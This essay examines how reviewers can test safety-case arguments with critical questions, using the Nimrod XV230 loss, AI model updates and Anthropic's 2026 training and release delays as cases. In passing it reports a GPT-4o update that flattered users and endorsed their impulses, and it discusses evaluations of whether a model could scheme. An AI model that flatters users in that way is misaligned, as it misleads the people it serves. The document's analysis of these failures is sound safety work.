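In September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel reached a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of its tanks. The aircraft was lost, and all 14 people on board died. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left the fire hazard, H73, "Open" and "Unclassified" in the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's project team then wrongly rated it "Tolerable".

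Yuan and Kelly reconstruct the reasoning as an argument from historical data. In-service data put the probability of a fuel leak between one in a million and one in ten million, a standard classed that range as "Improbable", and so the hazard was improbable. They pair each of their questions with a criticism, mostly from Haddon-Cave's report:

| Question | Criticism | Effect on the step |
|---|---|---|
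| Is the source credible? | The incident database might have missed minor leaks | The true rate may be higher |
| Does it agree with other sources? | Maintenance staff thought couplings leaked far more often than generic data for the MRA4, the planned replacement aircraft, suggested | Data from one aircraft may not fit another |
| Does the rate really amount to "Improbable"? | Quantitative risk assessment is an art, and cannot replace engineering judgement | The label needs its own justification |
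| Does the past represent the future? | Something that has never happened may still happen | The same doubt applies to every record |
| Have there been changes? | Engineers had modified the Nimrod for in-flight refuelling | The record may not cover a new source of fuel |

A question about changes should cover use and age as well as equipment. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel in the Nimrod fire most likely came from an overflow during in-flight refuelling, with a leaking coupling the second most likely source. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so later records would have included some refuelling. But *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that the air force used the ageing fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave also found that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe the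 aircraft as they were designed and ignore their deterioration.

The five questions are also limited because they all concern how often fuel leaks. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, objects that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources apart. A reviewer would need to ask the hazard avoidance scheme's question about adequate controls to find that problem.

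### Whether the questions would have saved XV230

Yuan and Kelly say that if someone had asked their five questions, H73 might have been judged correctly and the accident avoided. Haddon-Cave's finding that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss partly supports them. Much of the necessary information already existed in maintenance workers' experience and the aircraft's modification history.

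A list of questions would have helped with the Nimrod safety case only if somebody had been required to record the answers and had been able to refuse to sign. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in drawing up the safety case. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This too was an argument from historical data, but it was hard for a reviewer to question because it was left unstated.

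Another objection is that hindsight makes it easy to see which question mattered. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the aircraft would not have been passed as safe if they had known then what they knew now. (A news report of this testimony appears in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum.) In 2004 the team had a long list of hazards. If the numbering of H73 means there were at least 73, asking five questions about each would have produced at least 365 answers, most of them about hazards that never caused an accident.

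The objection is fairly weak as a defence of the project team, because the danger was visible before the accident. Army Technology reports that Baber called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. The objection is much stronger against Yuan and Kelly's claim. They proposed the scheme to analyse this accident, so the good fit between their questions and the criticisms is no evidence that the questions would work elsewhere. A fair test would be to give reviewers old safety cases without revealing which systems later failed, and to count false alarms as well as hazards found.

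### Proven in use, and the impact of changes

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a developer call a component "proven in use" if it has a clearly restricted function and documents show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The component's earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. The developer may count only periods of operation in which people would have detected and reported every failure. The Nimrod's incident database might not have met this last condition.

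If the conditions differ, the developer must carry out an impact analysis, using both analysis and tests to find out whether the differences matter. The standard also requires one when developers modify software. They work out which hazards the change could affect, return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the work from there.

An analysis triggered only by code changes would not have caught the Ariane fault, because the code had hardly changed. The proven-in-use conditions suit this case better, since a rocket's trajectory is a condition of use, but someone still has to think of listing it. The Inquiry Board wanted a mandatory statement of operating limits for every mission-critical device, which the next project could compare with its own flight plan.

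*MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for British military air safety cases, applies the same idea to whole aircraft. The safety case should define the aircraft, its equipment, the type of operation and the environment. When any of these falls outside the definition, the people responsible re-examine the existing argument. If it is no longer sufficient, they add a new argument about the differences ("deltas").

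### When one AI model replaces another

AI developers update their models often, and full testing is slow and expensive, so they have a strong reason to argue that a new model is much like the last. But the model itself has changed, whereas in Ariane's case the code stayed the same and the conditions changed. Further training can alter any of a model's billions of parameters, and nobody can yet trace each alteration to its effect on behaviour, so a developer can't isolate the changed part as a software engineer often can.

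Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) contains an argument of this kind. The company's policy at the time required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. The two criteria were a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines computing power with improvements in training methods), as judged by automated tests in risky areas, and six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion relative to Opus 4. It still repeated many of the tests and kept its stricter safeguards, so it did not have to rely much on the argument from likeness.

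This policy avoids one problem with chains of precedents by comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one. If each new model had three times the effective compute of the one before, none would reach the fourfold threshold relative to its predecessor. But the second would have nine times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so it would need a full assessment.

OpenAI used a cruder measure in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. A reviewer would want to know which dangerous abilities a non-frontier model could still have.

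An average score can hide a large gain in one area. Suppose a developer tests two models in ten areas, and the new model averages 71%, compared with 70% for the old one. The new model could have scored the same in nine areas and ten points higher in the tenth. If the tenth is writing software exploits and the success rate rose from 1% to 11%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts now has a 90% chance of at least one success, up from 18%.

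Capability scores may also be weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 after its standard evaluations and trials with users looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. None of the evaluations the company used to approve releases tested for this behaviour.

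The earlier model's result may itself be uncertain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the evaluations measured behaviour in specific tasks, but the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. Applying the result to a new model adds more uncertainty. If there is a 95% chance that the first model lacks an ability, and each of four updates has a 5% chance of adding it, there is only a 77% chance that the latest model lacks it.

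### Safety cases that change with the system

Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases "languish on shelves" once written. He recommended a single concise "Risk Case" for the whole life of each aircraft type, with front-line operators and maintainers playing a major part in keeping it current. According to the forum's news report, in August 2004 the project team graded an explosion in the bay as improbable. That November a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". If someone had been maintaining the safety case, it would have been a reason to reopen H73 almost two years before the accident.

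Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated version for AI in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). Developers link claims in the safety case to measurable indicators, and a change in an indicator can show which claims need review. In the example of the two models, if the developer had set a 5% limit on success at writing exploits, the rise to 11% would flag the claim that depends on that limit, even though the average score barely changed.

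A monitoring system can warn only about quantities that someone chose to measure, so reviewers must still ask what else has changed. For example, the engineers who reused Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 needed to ask how the new rocket's trajectory differed.

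## The step from "safe enough" to "deploy it"

Suppose a heart operation and a cosmetic operation each carry a 1% risk of death. A patient who would otherwise die within a year has good reason to accept the heart operation, but hardly anyone would accept the cosmetic one. The risk is the same, so the decision to go ahead must also depend on the benefit.

The evidence in a safety case supports factual claims, such as "the chance of an explosion at this plant is at most 1 in 10,000 a year". "Start the plant" is a practical conclusion, because it recommends an action. A developer who writes "the risk is below the limit, so the plant can start" moves from a factual claim to a practical conclusion in one sentence. The reviewer should treat that move as a separate step, which also depends on who set the limit, what the plant is for and what else the company could do.

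*Justifying Practical Reasoning* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney) treats arguments about action as presumptive but distinguishes them from arguments about belief. One difference is that two people can agree on every fact and still reasonably choose different actions, because one gives more weight to safety and the other to cost.

### Walton's practical reasoning scheme

Walton's basic scheme has two premises:

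- I have a goal, G.
- Action A is a means of achieving G.
- Therefore, I ought to do A.

It comes with five critical questions:

1. Do I have other goals that might conflict with G?
2. What other actions would achieve G?
3. Which of these actions is the most efficient?
4. Is it practically possible for me to do A?
5. What other consequences would A have?

Neither premise mentions risk, so the argument is complete if the goal is to make an antibiotic and the plant can make it. The entire safety case therefore answers part of the fifth critical question, and the reviewer still has to ask the other four.

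Opponents of an action often use a different scheme, the argument from negative consequences. They argue that nobody should do A because it will plausibly have bad consequences. This is a rebutting defeater, since an opponent can accept that the plant would make the antibiotic and still conclude that it should stay shut. Walton's critical questions for this scheme are how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether there are also good consequences. A safety case can answer the first two, but to answer the third, the developer has to say what the plant would achieve.

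The same scheme can also be used to argue against caution. If hospitals are short of the antibiotic, keeping the plant shut also has bad consequences, so a reviewer should ask about the effects of waiting as well as those of starting.

### Adding circumstances and values

Walton's basic version leaves out why the goal matters and what situation the action is meant to change. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a fuller scheme with five parts, shown here for the antibiotic plant:

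| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| In the current circumstances | Hospitals are short of an antibiotic, and the plant is ready |
| we should perform this action | Start production |
| which will result in new circumstances | The plant supplies two tonnes a month and carries a small risk of explosion |
| which will realise a goal | The shortage ends |
| which will promote a value | Patients' health |

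The new circumstances include everything that the action changes, whether or not anyone wants it. The goal is the part that the company wants.

The scheme yields 17 critical questions. Eight check whether each part is possible and leads to the next (for example, whether two tonnes a month would end the shortage) and whether the value is legitimate. Two check whether the circumstances are as described and whether other people will do their part. The remaining seven are about the choice itself. They cover other ways to get the same consequences, goal or value; side effects on that value or another; other values the action promotes; and worthwhile actions it rules out.

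The question about other people matters when an action's effect depends partly on another agent's choices (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*). For example, the plant ends the shortage only if its competitors don't cut production in response.

It is also useful to separate side effects that harm the value being promoted from those that harm a different value. An explosion would harm people's health, the same value that the antibiotic promotes, so the company can compare lives saved with lives lost. If the company's real value is profit, it must compare money with lives, and somebody has to say how much money a life is worth.

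### Three acceptance rules

Engineers and regulators usually apply a standing rule for when a risk is acceptable, rather than arguing each decision from scratch. Each rule depends heavily on one premise.

British law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant adopting a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An argument that a developer has met this rule depends on the premise that no better means is available at a reasonable cost. A low risk figure doesn't support that premise, so the developer needs a list of the measures it considered, and the reviewer can ask how thoroughly it searched.

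French railway engineers have long used a different rule, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The rule depends on the premise about current circumstances, which is that the existing level of risk is acceptable and that the new system will replace the old one. For example, if robot taxis are exactly as safe per mile as human drivers, but cheap fares double the distance people travel, road deaths will also double.

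A third rule considers only marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what others already offer. Eric Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models and found that they might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance them. They say these results contributed to the decision to release the models. The rule depends on the premise that others already offer something equivalent and will continue to. Like a chain of precedents, it also lets small increases add up. If each new release adds 5% to the risk from everything already available, the total nearly doubles after 14 releases.

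A useless product could satisfy all three rules, because none of them covers what the product is for. A developer who cites one of them still has to state the goal.

### A second relief valve, in numbers

Suppose the antibiotic plant has one pressure relief valve, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion each year. The company's limit is 1 in 5,000, so the plant is "safe enough". An explosion would kill five people and destroy £50 million of equipment. The plant will run for 20 years. A second valve of a different design would cost £100,000 and cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 a year.

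With one valve, the chance of an explosion over 20 years is about 0.2%, so the expected number of deaths is 0.002 × 5, or 0.01. With two valves, it is 0.001. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, close to the figure that British government departments use, the reduction in expected deaths is worth 0.009 × £2 million, or £18,000, and the second valve costs 5.6 times as much.

Whether a cost 5.6 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate is a value judgement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in the 1980s that costs might reasonably reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public. On those figures, the company could refuse to buy the valve if the five people were its own staff, but might have to buy it if they were neighbours.

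Answering the question about other consequences makes this dispute unnecessary. The second valve also prevents an expected £90,000 in equipment damage (0.0018 × £50 million), which brings its total benefit to £108,000, more than it costs.

The company must then decide when to start. The second valve will take three months to arrive, and waiting for it would cost £500,000 in lost sales. Running with one valve for those three months carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of an accident that would cost £60 million in lives and equipment, an expected loss of £1,500. The best option is therefore to start now and fit the second valve when it arrives, but a choice between only "deploy" and "wait" would leave that option out.

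The feasibility question could still change the answer. If fitters need to shut the plant for two weeks, lost sales add about £77,000 to the cost and the valve no longer pays for itself. The disproportion factor then matters again, because the company should spend at most £144,000 if the factor on the lives saved is three, and at most £270,000 if it is ten.

### Anthropic's two decisions of November 2026

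On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.

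Some news reports merged the two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. A reviewer needs to keep the decisions apart, because they have different goals:

| Part | Delaying training | Holding back release |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Alignment and security are below the standard Anthropic wants for its next generation | Misuse classifiers are below the standard that more capable models require |
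| Action | Begin pretraining in January or later | Release no new frontier model generally until the classifiers improve |
| New circumstances | Staff have at least six more weeks to improve both | The public goes without the new models for now |
| Goal | A better-aligned model whose weights are harder to steal | Less misuse |
| Value | Safety | Safety |

Anthropic also has a wider aim. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The November essay adds that responsible practices at one company can pressure others to match them.

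An obvious question about the training delay is whether it achieves its goal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

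This answer is damaging if the goal is to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Amodei did present the delay as a form of pacing, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the main stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training starts, and the estimate doesn't show whether six weeks is enough for that. Staffing is more relevant to that question. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. That makes improvement by January more plausible, but confirming it would require checking the state of the security and alignment work then.

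Asking about alternatives leads to a stronger criticism. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These milestones differ from "dangerous capabilities", so the comparison with two to three days is rough. Still, a waiting period for every new model looks like a better way to gain time than a single late start.

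Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei answers that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. These replies correspond to Walton's questions about feasibility and other goals. The reply about authoritarian states is also an argument from negative consequences, and it depends on predicting how other countries would respond to an American pause.

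In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks a different link, from the goal to the value. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and calls even the practices Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". On that view, even if Anthropic met its own higher standard in January, the next model might still be too dangerous to train.

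The release decision is easier to defend. Withholding general access prevents outsiders from misusing a model through it, whereas six more weeks may or may not produce better security. But legitimate users also have to wait, including people who would use the models to fix security flaws, and competitors may offer similar abilities in the meantime. The pause also doesn't address theft or a model that misbehaves inside the company. Anthropic needs other measures for those risks, and CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

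### Reasons written after the decision

A company can choose an action for one reason and give a different reason when it fills in the five parts. The critical questions may make this easier, because the writer can use them to see which objections to prepare for.

Some readers suspected this of the training delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that moving researchers to safety work is costly, and that somebody would probably expose a sham. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but that is poor evidence of why the company acted.

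A decision can be right even if its stated reasons came later, but the real reason matters because it affects what happens next. Amodei says Anthropic will delay training further if security is still poor in January. It should do so if it delayed training to improve security, but if the delay merely suited its schedule, training will probably start in January regardless.

A record of rejected alternatives makes such reasons easier to check, provided people write and date it before the decision. It should give the reason for rejecting each option and the finding that would reopen the question. The antibiotic company might write: "Rejected: wait for the second valve. Lost sales would far exceed the expected loss from an explosion. Reconsider if the estimated chance of an explosion rises above 1 in 5,000 a year." If a later inspection finds corrosion in the first valve, the company can't easily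 claim that its original reason still applies.

Decision-makers can evade this by listing only weak alternatives, or by defining the goal so narrowly that just one option achieves it. American law requires federal agencies to study alternatives before they approve projects that significantly affect the environment. When the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted a new reservoir, the US Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying the city and a neighbouring water district from a single source, which excluded using two smaller sources. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* that the agency had never justified this restriction. The court could examine the restriction because the agency had stated the project's purpose in writing.

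A reviewer can reduce the problem by adding at least one alternative that the decision-makers did not choose. For Anthropic's delay, that might be a longer postponement or a limit on Anthropic's research computing power. The reviewer should also ask for the training schedule from before the decision. Anthropic might not want to publish it, but METR's embedded staff could check whether pretraining had been due to start in November.

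## Writing questions for a new scheme and judging whether the list is complete

Reviewers sometimes find a step in a safety argument that no published list of critical questions fits. For example, the manager of a flour mill installs a smoke detector made for offices and writes, "An independent laboratory certified this detector, so it is safe to use in the mill." This step uses the component reuse scheme, which Yuan and Kelly did not write out, so the reviewer has to supply the premises and questions.

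### Deriving the questions

The method has four stages:

1. Write out the scheme with every premise it needs.
2. For each premise, write a question about how premises of that kind usually turn out to be false.
3. For each known exception, meaning a circumstance in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, ask whether it applies.
4. For each independent reason that could count against the conclusion, ask whether anyone has found one.

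Stage 2 looks for undermining defeaters, stage 3 for undercutting ones and stage 4 for rebutting ones. The smoke detector argument follows this scheme:

- A certifier found that component C meets requirement R in one setting.
- The component in the new setting is the same as the one the certifier examined.
- The new setting resembles the old one in everything that affects whether C meets R.
- Therefore C is safe to use in the new setting.

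The method gives nine questions:

| Target | Question | An answer that would weaken the mill's argument |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | What did the certifier find, and is the certificate still valid? | The laboratory withdrew the certificate last year |
| Second premise | Has the maker changed the design, parts or software since then? | The maker now buys a cheaper sensor |
| Third premise | Which conditions here did the certifier not test? | Flour dust clogs the sensor |
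| Exception | Could the certifier have missed a fault? | The laboratory only read the maker's own test report |
| Exception | Is R strict enough for this system? | R allows 60 seconds to raise the alarm, and the mill needs it in 10 |
| Exception | Could the component cause a hazard that R doesn't cover? | A spark from the detector could ignite flour dust |
| Exception | Does the rest of the system use the component as the certifier assumed? | The mill's alarm panel ignores the detector's fault signal |
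| Conclusion | Has the component failed in service anywhere? | Two bakeries had fires that the same model missed |
| Conclusion | Do tests in the new setting contradict the certificate? | The detector missed three of ten smoke tests in the mill |

The exceptions are the hardest part because nobody can derive them from the scheme. Godden and Walton quote the philosopher J. Anthony Blair's view that exceptions come from knowing the circumstances in which normally good reasoning fails. A logician who knew nothing about flour would probably not think of the spark. Reviewers can collect exceptions from accident reports, standards and people who work with the equipment.

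Existing lists are weakest at stage 4. Of the 168 critical questions in Walton's 2008 catalogue, Lumer classed 81 as concerning the premises, 77 as concerning the link and only three as attacking the conclusion directly, with seven unclear. Yuan and Kelly's lists have the same weakness, since only the schemes for fault trees and historical data include a question about independent evidence against the conclusion. A reviewer using the validation testing scheme, for example, should add "Has the system failed anywhere outside the tests?"

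### Gaps in two of the safety schemes

Yuan and Kelly ask only one question about formal verification, whether the analysts performed it properly. This question does not cover two doubts that they raise in their discussion. The mathematical model may not match the running system, and the specification may be wrong, as they believe it was in the Warsaw accident.

A mismatch between model and system is an exception to this scheme, because the proof can be flawless while the real system violates its specification. A wrong specification doesn't undermine the scheme's conclusion, which is only that the system conforms to its specification. It undermines the developer's further inference that the system is safe. None of the ten schemes deals directly with that inference, so a reviewer who relies on the lists might never question the specification. The simplest remedy is to add a question about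 whether the specification is right to the lists for formal verification and verification testing, since both lack one.

Missing questions also distort any score based on a list. A developer who answers the single formal verification question has 100% coverage on Chang and Chang's measure. Adding the two missing questions cuts this to 33%, even though the safety case hasn't changed. Anyone who reports a coverage score should therefore say which list they used.

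The redundancy scheme has another gap. Yuan and Kelly explain that redundant components often run in parallel while a voting system compares their outputs, but neither of their two questions is about the voter. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 demands, independently, and the voter accepts any output that two of them share. At least two versions will fail together about three times in a million demands. If the voter itself fails once in 10,000 demands, it causes about 97% of the system's failures. The developer could answer both published questions well, about the shared specification and the different designs, even if no one had examined the voter.

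### Three senses of "complete"

**Covering the scheme.** A list is complete in this sense if it has a question for every premise and for the link. Anyone can check this with the scheme on paper. Yuan and Kelly's functional decomposition scheme fails the check. One of its premises is that no functions interact hazardously, but its only question is whether the list of functions is complete. (They do expect the developer to support that premise with further arguments.)

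Whether a list of critical questions counts as complete depends on how the scheme is written. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note in *Argumentation Schemes*, a paper on computer models of argument, that a number of schemes exist in subtly different versions. Leaving out a premise makes the list easier to complete. For example, if the reuse scheme had no premise that the two components are the same, its list could count as complete without a question about design changes.

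To check that the list covers every failure seen so far, a reviewer takes a collection of past failures and names, for each one, the question and the answer that would have exposed it. Naming the answer matters because a question such as "Could anything else go wrong?" applies to every accident but wouldn't have prevented any. For Ariane 5, the reviewer could name the question about untested conditions and the answer that the new rocket gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.

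A list can be complete in this sense only for a particular collection on a particular date. Companies don't report every failure, and the list may need a new question after the next accident. It should therefore have a date and a person responsible for updating it.

No finite list of critical questions can cover every way a presumptive argument could fail. If good answers to the list ruled out every way for the conclusion to be false, the premises and answers together would prove it, and the argument would no longer be presumptive. Godden and Walton therefore hold that an evaluation can be closed only in relation to a specified body of information.

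Deductive steps are an exception because a reviewer need only ask whether each premise is true and whether each inference is valid. But this moves the uncertainty into the premises. For example, the proof that the insulin pump's code never commands an overdose relies on the premise that the pump runs the code as written.

A reviewer can reasonably insist that a list of critical questions cover its scheme, and can expect it to cover a named collection of failures. A developer who says the list covers everything that could go wrong is claiming too much.

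### What justifies a scheme and its questions

A pattern of reasoning isn't good just because people often use it. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, Blair (1998) complained that Walton had not explained what gives a scheme its authority, or how to decide which questions it should have and how many.

Blair's own answer is based on consistency. Suppose a reviewer accepts the premises about the smoke detector, agrees that arguments of this kind normally work and has found no exception, but still denies that the detector is safe. The reviewer is assuming an exception without evidence of one. Blair adds that each scheme needs its own account of why its premises support its conclusion. Expert opinion supports a claim because experts know things about their field, and what they know is true. A driver who objects to a speeding ticket because the police ignored faster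 cars relies on fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar cases.

Such an account also helps with writing questions. A certificate from another setting is useful because the certifier examined properties that the component keeps when it moves. Exceptions are therefore likely where a property changes with the setting or where safety depends on something outside the component.

Blair overstates what good answers to the critical questions achieve. Blair writes that if they show that none of the exceptions applies, there is "simply no reason whatever to deny the conclusion". That would be true only if the list of questions covered every possible exception.

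The philosopher Robert Pinto argued that schemes have no authority of their own, because some arguments that fit them give no support to their conclusions. Godden and Walton reply that this would also discredit deductively valid forms, since a valid argument can have false premises. Their reply only partly succeeds. In a valid argument, the conclusion follows from the premises whatever the subject, but an argument from expert opinion can have true premises and still be worthless if experts in that field do no better than chance. Pinto's point is a good reason not to accept an argument just because it fits a scheme.

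Lumer goes further and counts 79 of the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in Walton's catalogue as invalid, meaning that true premises do not make the conclusion acceptable. Only 18 of these are easy to repair. The catalogue also gives no critical questions for 49 entries, some of them among the 79. Lumer considers the questions useful pointers to weak spots but says they cannot explain why an argument that survives them deserves belief. For that, someone must first state a standard, such as the rules of probability, that connects the premises to the conclusion.

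Lumer illustrates this with the argument from position to know. Two of its three questions are only about whether the premises are true. The third, about honesty, could also become a premise. No questions would then remain, but an honest witness in a position to know can still be wrong. Lumer therefore adds a success rate, like the 95% in the earlier example about experts, and a premise that the listener has no better information. The conclusion becomes that the statement is 95% likely to be true. Questions about exceptions then serve to test whether better information exists.

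Walton's side has offered several replies:

- **New information can always defeat a presumptive argument, so no fully systematic justification is possible.** Godden and Walton made this point in 2007. Lumer answers that new information makes the old argument out of date without showing that it was a bad inference from what people knew at the time. This answer is convincing, since weather forecasters also revise their probabilities without abandoning probability theory.
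- **Probabilities cannot represent a clash between two good sources.** Walton argued in 1996 that a claim and its denial cannot both be more than 50% likely. Lumer answers that the second source is new information, so the listener has to recalculate. If the two sources are independent and equally reliable, they cancel out, and the probability returns to what it was before either spoke.
- **The schemes are justified by their usefulness.** Walton and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2013 that people who rely on experts, unless they have a reason not to, will hold more true beliefs and make better choices. Lumer welcomes the approach but points out that they only sketched it, and for a single scheme.

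A more practical reply is that reviewers seldom have the numbers. Nobody knows how often certified components are safe in new settings, and an invented 95% would make the argument look more precise than it is. But a reviewer can meet much of Lumer's demand by writing down why the link normally holds and what would break it. Where numbers exist, Chang and Chang sensibly suggest using critical questions as a quick first screen and formal tests to settle the matter. For validation testing, the question about statistical significance is the screen, and the 3/n bound can show whether the number of tests supports the claim.

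### Questions written by language models

Language models are another source of questions. In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri compared questions from Walton's lists with questions from two models, Llama-2 and Zephyr. They used 21 speeches from American election debates and a BBC radio programme. Filling in Walton's templates gave 129 questions about 51 arguments. The researchers corrected the grammar of about four in ten of these questions by hand.

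The models produced 495 candidates, of which 308 were relevant to the speech. The others brought in new topics, criticised claims that the speaker had not made, were too general or weren't questions. The researchers then matched the relevant questions to particular arguments and asked whether an answer could make the argument less acceptable. This left 137 valid questions, 28% of the 495. Some applied to more than one argument, so they formed 207 valid pairs of question and argument.

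Only 52 of the 207 pairs, or 25%, matched a question from Walton's lists. The models also missed at least 77 of the 129 theory questions, since 52 matches can account for at most 52 of them. The two sources tended to produce different types of question:

| Type of question | From Walton's lists (129) | From the models (207) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| Relation between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
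| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definition of a term | 0 | 34 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| Source | 14 | 6 |

The questions about definitions are a useful addition. The list for the smoke detector has none, but a reviewer should ask what kind of smoke the certificate refers to, because some detectors respond much faster to smouldering fires than to open flames. The shortage of questions about exceptions is more worrying, because the derivation method cannot produce them without outside knowledge.

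When the researchers added a definition of critical questions to the prompt, the share of relevant questions fell from 81% to 71% for Llama-2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr. Both models often produced general questions that would fit any argument. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to what a reviewer would get today.

Later work has produced larger tests. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and tests 11 models without giving them examples. In a shared task the same year, competing systems had to write three useful questions for each of 34 speeches. According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, a program compared each question with hand-labelled reference questions and gave it the label of the closest one if the similarity was at least 0.6. Human judges assessed the rest.

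The human judges were important because automatic scoring alone would give no credit for a question that resembled nothing on the reference list, even if it identified a failure that nobody had thought of. The task also rewarded three good questions per speech, so a high score does not show that a system can write a complete list.

A reviewer can still use a model's list to estimate how many questions are missing, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the reviewer writes nine questions about the smoke detector and a model independently writes 12, with six on both lists. The model's list includes six of the reviewer's nine, or two thirds. If it includes the same share of all the questions worth asking, there are about 18 in total. The two lists together contain 15, so about three are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because obvious questions tend to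 appear on both lists. To find them, the reviewer should ask somebody who has worked in a flour mill.

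## When an unanswered question is a defect

If a reviewer asks nine questions about a step and the developer answers seven, one of the two unanswered questions may defeat the argument while the other has no effect on it. The reviewer therefore needs a way to tell them apart.

### Fallacies as misused schemes

Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, treats many fallacies as good patterns of argument used badly, whereas logic textbooks usually list them as bad arguments. On this view, a fallacy looks better than it is because it follows a familiar shortcut. For example, "An expert says so, therefore it is true" is a shortcut for the scheme for expert opinion that skips the questions of whether the expert knows the field, is honest and has evidence. People trust such shortcuts because they often work. Walton cites a test for heart attack patients that uses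 at most three facts, yet identifies those at high risk more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

Walton matches twelve major fallacies to schemes in this way, including false analogy and the slippery slope. An arguer can also misuse a scheme by refusing to let anyone question it. If a reviewer asks what a corrosion engineer measured and the developer replies, "You're not a corrosion engineer", the reply may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Walton considers refusing questions worse than carelessly taking the shortcut, because it treats a presumptive argument as proof.

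Walton uses the word "fallacy" only for serious errors of reasoning, not for an argument whose only fault is a false premise. That distinction matters less in a safety review, because a wrong figure for the thickness of a tank wall can lead to deaths as easily as a fallacy can.

A reader who looks for fallacies stops only when a passage looks wrong, and so may miss fallacies that look like good arguments. Someone who works from critical questions asks them about every step, including those that look sound. A question also invites an answer, whereas popular textbooks on fallacies make defeating other people's arguments the goal, as Hundleby (2010) argues in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*. Working from critical questions takes longer, however, and can miss faults that don't belong to any scheme.

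### What asking a question does

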